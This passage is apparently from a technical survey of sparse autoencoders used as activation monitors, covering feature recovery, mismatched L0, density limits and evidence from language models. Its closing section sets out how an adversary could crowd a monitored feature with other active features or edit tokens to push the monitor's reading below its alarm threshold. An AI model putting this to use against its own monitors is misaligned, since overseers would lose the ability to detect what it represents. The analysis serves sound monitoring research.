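Theorists disagree about whether the training objective itself is at fault. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives conditions, including one on feature sparsity, under which the global minima of the loss correspond to the correct features. Under those conditions, wrong solutions are local minima where training gets stuck. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) argues that the objective itself can favour merging or splitting features, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. A one-step ReLU encoder adds further error.

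These results need not conflict, because in both, recovery depends on the structure of the data. The ICML paper also shows that finding a feature's direction doesn't guarantee finding the inputs on which it is active, or vice versa. The two coincide under special conditions, for example when inputs with a single active feature dominate. A monitor needs to detect when a feature is active, and in the shrinking example the SAE has every direction right but still misses an active feature.

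Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested what ordinary training finds. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 1/32, so about eight were active at once, with strengths between 1 and 2. In some settings, Plascencia nested features in pairs, so that one could be active only when its partner was. The SAEs had ReLU encoders and an $\ell_1$ penalty. A run counted as a full recovery if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

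None of the 200 runs in the main experiment recovered the dictionary, and only 0.42% of the features had a matching latent. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect, so an engineer who checked only the reconstruction error would not have noticed the failure. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training method also failed to recover the dictionary, although 1,100 of those had only 128 latents and so could not have succeeded.

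The codes were far too dense. Without nesting, about 123 of the 256 latents fired on an average input, compared with eight active true features. Across the ten settings of the main experiment, the share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the share of true features that were active. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, doubling the training time raised the median similarity between a true feature and its closest latent only from 0.727 to 0.729. In another setting, using 512 latents instead of 256 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

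Density is a plausible cause. By the rule of thumb, a sparse decoder needs about 55 dimensions to recover eight active features, so with the true dictionary it would be just inside its limit. By the Gaussian formulas, a one-step encoder needs between 230 and 355. Plascencia's encoders therefore could not have read the features reliably even with the true dictionary, so training may have done little to favor that dictionary.

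Plascencia's experiment doesn't isolate density. Nesting reduced the average number of active features from eight to about four without improving recovery, but it also made the features depend on one another. The experiment used a single random dictionary and did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied density in activations they generated from random dictionaries, with feature strengths between 0 and 1. They compared SAEs with FISTA, which solves for each input's code separately. One version of FISTA used the true dictionary, and another learned its own by alternating between solving for the codes and updating the directions.

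One experiment used 1,000 features and increased the number active at once, $k$, adding dimensions so that a sparse decoder could still recover the code. FISTA with the true dictionary remained almost perfect at detecting whether a target feature was above one half, even in feature combinations absent from training. The best single SAE latent fell towards chance as $k$ rose, and so did the best single entry of the code from FISTA with a learned dictionary. Both versions of FISTA use the same solver, so the second version's failure must come from the directions it learned. This is the clearest evidence that dense training data makes the dictionary harder to learn, even when the activations still contain enough information to recover the code.

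The simulations behind the rule of thumb fixed $k$ at 3, 5 or 10 and varied the ratio $d/n$. Recovery was measured by pairing each true feature with one latent and averaging the correlations between true and recovered strengths. FISTA with the true dictionary went abruptly from failure to near-perfect recovery at the transition. SAEs improved more gradually and levelled off at a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5, even with plenty of dimensions.

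### An L0 that does not match the data

An SAE with the wrong L0 can also learn the wrong directions, even from data that is sparse enough. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this in a toy model with 50 features in 100 dimensions. The features are all perpendicular to one another, so they don't interfere. An average of 11 are active at once, and some pairs occur together more often than chance, others less often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on 15 million samples.

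With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. With L0 at 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were affected most. With L0 at 18, the SAE also learned mixed directions, but many of its latents were still correct.

A smaller version has five features, two of them active on average, and feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. During training, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0's direction. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent while the others were present, those latents picked up a negative amount of its direction. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

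Mixing happens because a latent that points partly along a second feature can reconstruct some of that feature when the SAE can't use another latent for it. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per input, and there are two features with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, both of strength 1 when active. Feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. If latent 1 points exactly along $f_1$, the squared error is 0 when feature 1 is alone and 1 when both are active, so the average over all inputs is 0.4. If it points along $0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$, the errors are 0.31 and 0.08, and the average falls to 0.15.

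Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for a TopK SAE without biases whose encoder and decoder share their weights. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. Let $A$ be the event that both features are active, at strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the encoder selects latent $i$ and leaves out latent $j$. The expected loss then changes at the rate

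$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\, P(A)\, \mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

On all other inputs, the tilt changes the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. If $A$ ever happens, a small tilt therefore reduces the loss, and gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary.

The formula favours only positive mixing, so it doesn't explain the negative mixing in the toy model. The SAEs trained there had biases, which the theorem leaves out. A bias can supply the average contribution of the missing features, so mixing probably helps only when it tracks departures from that average. This would also explain why uncorrelated features did not mix.

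The theorem's condition holds whenever some inputs have more than $K$ active features. If density varies, setting $K$ to the average is therefore not enough for a TopK SAE, because every input above the average creates some pressure to mix features. BatchTopK can give those inputs more latents, which is probably why it learned the toy features exactly at the average L0.

This also makes reconstruction error a bad guide to choosing an SAE. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0, so an engineer who chose the one with the lower error would reject the correct dictionary.

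Starting with too low an L0 caused errors that raising it later did not fully correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually raised L0 from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end, but the SAE learned the correct features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise if many latents share parts of the same features. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers using a few latents each, tested on more than 100 tasks, did best at an L0 near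 200.

Most of the open SAEs the paper examines have an L0 below 100. If the toy-model results also hold for those SAEs, many of their latents mix several features. For example, a latent for home addresses might include part of the direction for personal names, because the two often occur together. A text full of names could then trigger a false alarm.

The estimate of 200 is rough. In one Gemma layer, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single correct L0 for all latents. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to fire too often and others not often enough. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK at high L0, possibly because each latent has its own threshold.

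### The dictionary or the encoder

To find out which part of an SAE causes its poor recovery, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA. This made little difference for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and the correlation with the true strengths stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. When FISTA learned its own dictionary, the correlation reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. With 5,000 features, using the best sparsity penalty for FISTA raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the result with the true dictionary.

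They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, although one of their appendices blames the encoder for the plateau at 0.2 to 0.5. TopK with 100 features is an exception, because its dictionary was mostly right and its encoder was the main problem, as the estimates for one-step encoders would suggest. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA reached a correlation of 0.87 using that dictionary. In another experiment with 100 features and 10 active, the TopK SAE's own codes scored only about 0.35 to 0.45. At this size, only about half of the latents TopK selected were correct.

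TopK may have learned better directions because its L0 matched the number of active features. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs switched on about 90% of their latents in the small problems, when only 10 features were active. An L0 nine times too high should damage the dictionary, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The same explanation could apply to Plascencia's SAEs, since none of the penalties in the main experiment brought their L0 close to the true number of active features.

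The encoder can also affect the dictionary during training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the FISTA-based method to continue updating the SAE dictionaries. With 100 features, every SAE dictionary improved and reached the same final score as one that started from random directions. The TopK dictionary went from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of updates, while a random one needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. The activations therefore contained enough information to correct the directions. SAE training had not used it, perhaps because the dictionary had adapted to an encoder that could not separate the features.

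On a problem with 100 features, the ReLU and TopK SAEs barely improved even with 100,000 training samples, and the JumpReLU SAE's correlation fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. The FISTA-based method improved from a correlation of about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000.

With 5,000 features, neither the SAEs nor the FISTA-based method found the right directions, and the average cosine similarity was only 0.2 to 0.35. But these runs used 5,000 training samples with 10 active features each, so each feature was active in only about 10 samples on average, and in about five when there were 10,000 features. The failure may be due to a shortage of data as much as to the difficulty of learning a large dictionary.

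The FISTA-based method brought small gains on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification datasets and compared these classifiers with probes on the raw activations.

| Model | FISTA, learned dictionary | SAE | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

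On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.2 points, and beat the raw-activation probe on six. The margin over the probe was only about 0.2 points on each model, which would rarely justify solving an optimisation problem for every token. The Pythia experiment used just 50,000 training tokens, compared with 500 million for each SAE in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main language-model experiments. The test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, so these figures don't measure how the methods handle unusual inputs.

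### New combinations and denser inputs

To study unusual inputs, Barin-Pacela and colleagues returned to synthetic data. A target feature occurred only with features from one half of the dictionary during training, and only with features from the other half at test time. The test inputs contained new combinations of features, although every feature had appeared in training and the number active at once was unchanged.

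FISTA with the true dictionary handled new combinations of features well. A classifier on its codes was about 97% accurate at detecting whether the target was above one half, because the solver doesn't depend on which features occurred together in training. SAEs did much worse on new combinations than on familiar ones. With 100 features and at least 1,000 training samples, the classifier reached 88% accuracy on codes from FISTA with a learned dictionary, 68% on raw activations, and less than that on SAE codes.

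A geometric example shows how a linear monitor can fail here without any increase in density. The example uses the three-colour directions, with red's doubled in length. The monitor must detect when red is above one half. In training, red and blue each occur only with green. One straight line separates these inputs perfectly. It runs parallel to the green direction, so adding green never moves an input across it.

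Now let red occur with blue. Adding blue moves the activation towards the wrong side of the line, so the monitor detects red only if

$$f_{\text{red}} > \frac{1 + f_{\text{blue}}}{2}$$

If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the monitor misses half of the inputs on which red is above 0.5. It raises no false alarms, so its overall accuracy is still 75%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy for a range of angles and show that all the errors are misses whenever the three directions surround the origin, as they do here.

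A larger encoder didn't solve the problem. In a similar example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder. The SAE then recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly, but it encoded every input with the new pair as one of the familiar pairs. On those inputs, a monitor using this SAE would report features that usually occur together instead of the ones actually present.

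None of these experiments tests an SAE on inputs denser than its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, for example, used the same $k$ for training and testing. The earlier miss and false-alarm estimates for a fixed encoder should apply if the SAE has learned the right directions, but dense inputs could do more harm if its L0 was too low. A latent that has picked up part of many related features would read too high when those features are active together, even if the model stores all the features in perpendicular directions.

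Such a test would have to separate the effect of density on accuracy from the effect of new feature combinations, because an input with more active features than any training example necessarily contains a new combination. It would have to compare new combinations at the training density with new combinations at higher densities, using the same frozen SAE.

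## What has been measured on language models

Whether a real monitor is near its density limit depends on $k$, the number of features active in the activations it reads. Nobody has measured $k$ directly in a language model, because that would require the true list of features. The assumption that $k$ is small rests partly on intuition. Garg and colleagues defend it by observing that any one text expresses only a small fraction of all possible concepts. Researchers have estimated $k$ indirectly and measured several things that may depend on it.

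### Estimates of the number of active features

L0 is the easiest number to report, but it depends heavily on the SAE. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) lists the mean L0 of the SAEs it used on a 42-layer Gemma model. For the SAEs with about 131,000 latents, it is 52 at layer 12, 30 at layer 13 and 56 at layer 14. Each layer only adds to the activation it receives, so the number of features is unlikely to fall by almost half and then nearly double. The jumps more likely come from the sparsity settings of the individual SAEs. Across all the Gemma SAEs listed, mean L0 ranges from 30 to 73.

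In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) looked for a better measure of how many features are active at once. They learned a dictionary by sparse coding, computed the feature strengths for each activation, and divided their sum by the largest one. If $k$ features are active at equal strength, the result is $k$. On synthetic data, this ratio matched the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. A variant that also penalises poor reconstruction behaved similarly and was more stable, so they used it on language models. For the token embeddings of small BERT, TinyStories and GPT-style models, the variant stayed within its reliable range, which suggests that fewer than about 20 features were active.

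Token embeddings are a favourable case because they are the fixed vectors a model starts from and contain nothing about the surrounding text. In four small BERT models running on Wikipedia abstracts, activations became less sparse with depth and then sparser again near the end. The measure also cannot distinguish 30 active features from 300, and it gives little weight to weak ones. For example, one feature at strength 10 and 100 features at strength 1 give a ratio of 11, though 101 features are active.

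The highest estimate comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose two indirect measures both pointed to an L0 of about 200 in Gemma-2-2B. That model has 2,304 dimensions. If it also has 16 features per dimension, in random directions and equally strong when active, the estimates have very different consequences for a monitor with its threshold at one half:

| Active features | Basis for the estimate | Standard deviation of the interference | Chance of missing the monitored feature | Absent features that read above one half |
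|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Top of the reliable range of Deng and colleagues | 0.09 | Under 0.001% | Under 1 |
| 60 | Typical L0 of open SAEs | 0.16 | 0.1% | 36 |
| 200 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 0.29 | 4.5% | 1,600 |

By the rule of thumb, a sparse decoder for this model would start to fail at about 225 active features. A one-step encoder that must read every feature correctly would fail at somewhere between 27 and 43, depending on its threshold. If the estimate of 200 active features is right, ordinary text is already close to the decoder's limit and several times past the encoder's. If the estimate of 20 is right, ordinary text is below both limits, and only an unusual input would make either one fail.

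Real features also differ in strength, which increases the interference. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports an average of 22.4 active latents per text at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, with a mean strength of 714 and a median of 518. Interference depends on the average squared strength, which is at least the square of the mean. If these latents correspond to features and their directions have equal length, then each active feature causes, on average, at least as much interference as 1.9 features of median strength.

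In the same measurements, the median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, compared with twice the threshold for a clean reading in the running example. About 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of their thresholds, so a drop of a tenth of the threshold would switch them off. The paper describes this margin as comfortable. That is true for checking that latents really are active on ordinary text, but interference on a dense input could be much larger than a tenth of the threshold.

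### Text complexity

Two of the SAEs with adaptive budgets use more latents on complex inputs, but this is weaker evidence about density than it seems. Among the six sample texts that Yao and colleagues show, their SAE allotted 95 latents to one that GPT-4.1-mini had scored 1.2 for complexity and 294 to one scored 9.6. The SAE bases its budgets on predicted complexity, so this relationship is built in. Its better reconstruction suggests that complex texts benefit from extra latents, but its different training procedure may explain some of the improvement.

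One of the six texts had a budget of 298 latents but activated only 242, presumably because no others scored above zero. If the SAE's encoder directions were random, about half of its 16,384 latents would score above zero on any input. A trained encoder apparently keeps most latents well below zero, so its interference may differ from the random interference in the running example.

Stępień and colleagues avoid the circularity because their SAE learns its budgets without complexity labels. Their evidence for text is a set of examples from Gemma-2-2B, where sentences that need more context and background knowledge get larger budgets. They tested images more thoroughly. Pictures containing text or several objects got the largest budgets, and removing content from a picture reduced its budget. But the budget is not a simple count of the concepts in an input. Covering content with black rectangles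 reduced it less than blurring the content or painting it over with background, apparently because the SAE treated the rectangles' sharp edges as information.

Neither study varied only the number of active features. A complex text also differs from a simple one in vocabulary, subject and style, and may contain features that the SAE learned poorly because they are rare. Tests on unfamiliar domains have the same problem, because a new domain changes which features are active as well as how many.

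### Reconstruction error and the possible dense component

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) is the most detailed study of what SAEs fail to reconstruct. It examines the error vector $h - \hat h$ for 329 open SAEs, using Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B run on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and the Llama SAEs use TopK with $K = 50$.

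A linear regression on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the SAE's reconstruction error. A linear map from the activation explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, with the highest figures for narrow, very sparse SAEs.

Engels and colleagues explain the first result with a simple case. Suppose the features are perpendicular and feature $i$ always has strength $s_i$ when active. Adding up all the feature directions, each multiplied by its usual strength, gives a vector $a$ such that

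$$a \cdot h = \sum_{i \in S} s_i^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2$$

where $S$ is the set of active features. The squared length of a sparse sum of features is then a linear function of the activation. The same holds approximately for nearly perpendicular features. They therefore think that much of the error consists of ordinary features that the SAE has not learned yet.

Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, possibly because these tokens have more active features. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the size of the error on each token, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents and a mean L0 near 60 on Gemma 2 9B. The token's L0 and the length of its activation vector were both much worse predictors than the full activation vector. This is the closest any of these studies comes to relating density to error within ordinary text, and it doesn't suggest a strong link. But it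 doesn't rule one out, because L0 is a poor measure of $k$ and a few very strong features can dominate the length of a vector.

Earlier work on the Gemma SAEs found that early tokens are easier to reconstruct, so Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each passage. Later tokens may have more active features because they have more context to draw on. They may also differ in other ways, including the larger norms that Goodfire saw in long contexts, so comparing early and late tokens cannot isolate the effect of the number of active features.

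Some of the error might never disappear, however wide the SAE. Gao and colleagues had found that reconstruction error seemed to level off above zero as SAEs grew, and suggested that activations contain something denser than SAE features. Engels and colleagues turn this into a model in which each activation is a sparse sum of features plus a "dense" component, such as noise or nonlinear structure, that no short list of directions can describe. "Dense" here does not refer to input density or to firing frequency. The SAE's error then has three parts:

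- the dense component
- features that the SAE has not learned
- mistakes that the SAE introduces itself

To estimate these parts, they split the error into what the linear map could and could not predict. In the middle layers, as SAEs with the same L0 became wider, the predictable part shrank while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. They checked the interpretation on artificial activations built from an SAE's own reconstructions, adding noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's own mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to its output. The unpredictable part therefore probably consists mostly of the SAE's mistakes. The case for a dense component in real activations is weaker, because it depends on extrapolating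 to SAEs much wider than any they studied.

If a dense component exists, it uses up some of a monitor's tolerance for interference. In the running example, suppose it accounts for a fifth of the activation's squared length when 100 features are active at strength 1. The features account for the other four fifths, which equal 100, so the dense component adds 25. If it points in a random direction, it interferes with each reading as much as 25 extra active features would.

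Engels and colleagues also tried their method on random directions, with 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions and about 100 active at once, a setting very similar to the running example. The method failed, although it had worked on artificial data built from real SAE directions. They suspect that real features have structure that random directions lack. The estimates in the running example are useful for comparing encoders, but they may therefore not match the error rates of a real monitor.

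A better encoder helped little on ordinary text. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B SAEs and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a greedy method that adds latents one at a time and adjusts their strengths, using the same number of latents on each token as the original encoder. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the unpredictable part of the error hardly changed. This fits the evidence from synthetic data that the dictionary is usually the bottleneck. The result may also mean that ordinary text is sparse enough for a one-step encoder, in which case a better encoder would help only on denser inputs.

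Even a precise curve of reconstruction error against density would not give a monitor's miss rate. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 3,200 latents explained about 67% of the variance when all features were equally common, but only three of the true directions had a close match in the learned dictionary. In another benchmark in the survey, matching-pursuit encoders improved reconstruction by using the overlaps between features, without identifying the features themselves. Vompa's finding that matching pursuit reconstructs language-model activations well is therefore not evidence that it would make a good monitor.

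### Latents that fire very often

Several studies of "dense" SAE latents look at how often latents fire. In a set of SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the two most frequently active latents always tracked position in the text. One fired more strongly later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, while the other fired more strongly near the beginning and was active on about 35%. Another common latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responded to repetition.

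In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens are artefacts of training. They mainly studied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. At layer 25, they removed all the directions that these latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no frequent latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, the new SAE did learn frequent ones. So the frequent latents reflect something in the model's activations.

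Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner pointing in almost the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues think that each pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative. An SAE needs two latents for such a quantity because a latent cannot be negative. Gao and colleagues had seen such pairs earlier and guessed that they were failures of optimisation. Sun and colleagues linked some of the frequent latents to position, parts of speech, the first letter of the next token, or the model's uncertainty about that token, but they explained fewer than half of the frequent latents.

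These results concern input density only indirectly. At layer 25, 21 latents related to first letters make up 20% of the frequent latents, so there are about 105 frequent latents. Each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they add at least ten to the average L0. Their interference is present on ordinary text, so a threshold calibrated on such text already allows for it.

The two kinds of density can change in opposite directions. Frequent latents become more common in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, whereas Deng and colleagues found that activations become sparser towards the last layers of BERT models. These are different models, but both results could be true of a single model.

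Frequent latents matter to a TopK encoder because they take up its limited places. If ten of 64 places usually go to frequent latents, only 54 remain for the others. Frequent latents also compete with one another. Gao and colleagues thought that the two position latents would have been active on more tokens if TopK had not cut off their lower values.

Sun and colleagues also found frequent latents whose meaning seems to depend on the text. One pair of these latents distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, they pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which latent's example texts the output resembled. For 11 pairs, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53 to 80% when they came from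 elsewhere. A monitor needs latents with stable meanings, so these would be unsuitable at any density.

### SAE latents against supervised probes

Comparisons with supervised probes test detection directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers on SAE latents with standard classifiers under four difficult conditions: scarce training data, unbalanced classes, mislabelled examples, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods and choosing the best method for each task did not consistently improve the results.

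When an SAE is tested on ordinary text, a poor result could mean that the SAE missed a feature or that the model never represented it. Models trained on board games reduce this ambiguity because the researcher knows the state of the board. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. The first test measured how well individual latents identified properties of the position, such as which piece stands on a given square. The second rebuilt the board from latents that had been right at least 95% of the time on training games.

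| Detector | Individual properties | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The probes show that a linear readout could extract the information from the activations. The SAEs recovered much of it when several latents were combined, but single latents were often poor detectors. A monitor that relies on one latent may therefore miss a feature even at normal density. Chess could also partly test the effect of density, because a position with 30 pieces has more active piece-and-square features than an endgame with six. Piece count also varies with move number, so the test would have to compare positions from the same stage of the game.

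More recent results are mixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found only small differences on familiar text. Goodfire's Rakuten classifier did better than probes on real messages, but it combined many latents, so a single latent with a threshold might not do as well. Real messages also differ from synthetic ones in wording, length and subject, and perhaps in density. None of these comparisons isolates density, so they do not show whether SAE latents or probes deteriorate faster as more features become active.

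### Whether trained models use superposition

The density limits assume that models store more features than they have dimensions. In late 2026, two publications from Goodfire challenged the evidence for this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the original examples. One of the most influential came from the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to be spread across several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now says that none do.

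Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not combine unrelated ones. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main role, another 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one role and how many weak activations are included.

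*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass through the model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A language model given a written description of a neuron could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several roles.

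If most useful features are neurons, a monitor can avoid much of the density problem by reading neurons directly. Each neuron has its own coordinate in its layer, so reading it picks up no cross-talk from the others, however many are active. But its value may already contain interference, because the neuron computes it from a dot product with the activation vector entering that part of the layer. A neuron for a broad concept may also be too general for a monitor that must detect something specific.

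The argument is weaker for SAE monitors, which usually read the activation vector that passes between layers. All the neurons write to this vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, but its activation vector has only 4,096 dimensions, so the directions in which the neurons write must overlap. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, a monitor reading this vector would still pick up cross-talk between neurons.

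*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the view that models build their representations from a fixed set of sparse features. It assumes that the representation of every text is an exact sum of at most $K$ features, and that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property for any $2K$ of them. It proves that, if the texts also cover enough combinations of features, no other dictionary satisfying the same property can describe every text exactly with fewer than $K$ features at a time. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ for some texts. Under these assumptions, the number of active features has a true value that does not depend on the SAE.

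They also prove that an SAE with too few latents learns the most common features first, if its sparsity is right. Features from a small SAE should therefore reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't assume sparsity, the overlap was mostly 0% and at most 15%. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in the largest, as the theory predicts.

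This is good evidence that SAEs find some stable features, but it doesn't measure how many are active at once. The researchers choose the SAE's sparsity, and a feature can reappear in every SAE whether a typical text contains 20 features or 200. Each vector also represents a whole text, while most monitors read one vector per token.

If Peng and colleagues are right, sparse-recovery theory and its density limits apply to language models. Their assumptions guarantee a unique code for inputs with up to $K$ active features. Denser inputs are excluded by definition, so the theory doesn't cover how a monitor behaves on them.

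Both groups could be partly right, because Cammarata's evidence concerns neurons inside the layers, while the results of Peng and colleagues concern the vectors that represent a text. Neurons with clear roles could write to a shared vector in which many features overlap. To find out whether that overlap limits a monitor, researchers would have to keep one feature at a fixed strength in a real model and measure the monitor's reading of that feature as they activate more of the others.

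## Whether an adversary could hide a feature behind many others

A text can be dense by accident, but an adversary could also make it dense on purpose. The aim would be to surround a monitored feature with so many other active features that its reading falls below the alarm threshold, while the model goes on using the feature. For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. Some set of other features lowers the monitored latent's reading below the threshold, even though the monitored feature is at full strength.
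2. A text can produce that set of features, at every position where the monitor would otherwise raise an alarm.
3. The model can still read the feature.
4. No other check notices the crowd.

The same text must also trigger the alarm once the extra features are removed. If it doesn't, the monitor misses the feature regardless of how many others are active.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of dense inputs against a monitor. The evidence on each requirement comes mostly from experiments designed for other purposes.

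### How precisely the adversary must choose

The limits for typical inputs assume that the active features are drawn at random from the dictionary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that an adversary does not choose features at random, and they conclude that sparse-recovery guarantees do not cover this case. Their conclusion is too strong for basis pursuit, which also has guarantees that hold for every active set when fewer features are active. But it is a fair warning about the one-step encoders that monitors use.

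Take the running example again, with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and every active feature at strength 1. To bring the monitored feature's expected reading down to the threshold, the overlaps of the extra features must add up to −0.5. The number of extra features this takes depends on how well the adversary can choose them:

| What the adversary can choose | Extra features needed |
|---|---|
| Any features in the dictionary | 9 |
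| Only features with a negative overlap, but not how negative | 40 |
| A mix in which 60% of the overlaps are negative, instead of half | 200 |
| Nothing, so the features are random | No number is enough |

With 9, 40 or 200 extra features chosen by an adversary, the monitor misses the hidden feature about half the time. Random features leave the expected reading at 1 however many are active. They cause misses only by increasing the scatter around that value, and with 400 active the miss rate is only 5.5%.

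An adversary who can freely choose which features to activate barely needs to increase density, since nine extra features among a hundred hardly change it. Activating many features is more useful to an adversary with poor control, because the larger number can compensate for imprecise selection.

Some encoders fail even when the active features are chosen at random. With 400 such features active, a TopK encoder that keeps 100 features misses the monitored feature 76% of the time, and a fixed threshold on scaled inputs misses it half the time. An adversary would not need to know anything about the dictionary to exploit either of these failures.

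Repeated attempts also help the adversary. At a miss rate of 5.5%, about one in 18 random sets of 400 active features hides the feature from a fixed-threshold monitor. With 100 active features, about one in 1,400 does. The adversary can exploit these odds only if it can see when the monitor raises an alarm or has a copy of the monitor.

### Whether text can produce such activations

An adversary chooses only the tokens, and the model computes the features from them, so many sets of features may be impossible to produce. In the running example there are more than $10^{323}$ sets of 100 features, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives only about $10^{102}$ texts of 20 tokens, so texts that short can't produce most of the sets. There are more texts of 64 tokens than there are sets, but even those texts may not produce a set the adversary wants.

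The best evidence that an adversary can control features well enough by editing text comes from Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They tried to switch a chosen latent on or off by replacing or adding a single token in texts of about 5 to 30 tokens. They tested JumpReLU SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and TopK SAEs on Llama 3 8B. The edit worked for more than 60% of the chosen latents, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off. They could not switch on the latents least active on a text, probably because many of those latents never fire on any input.

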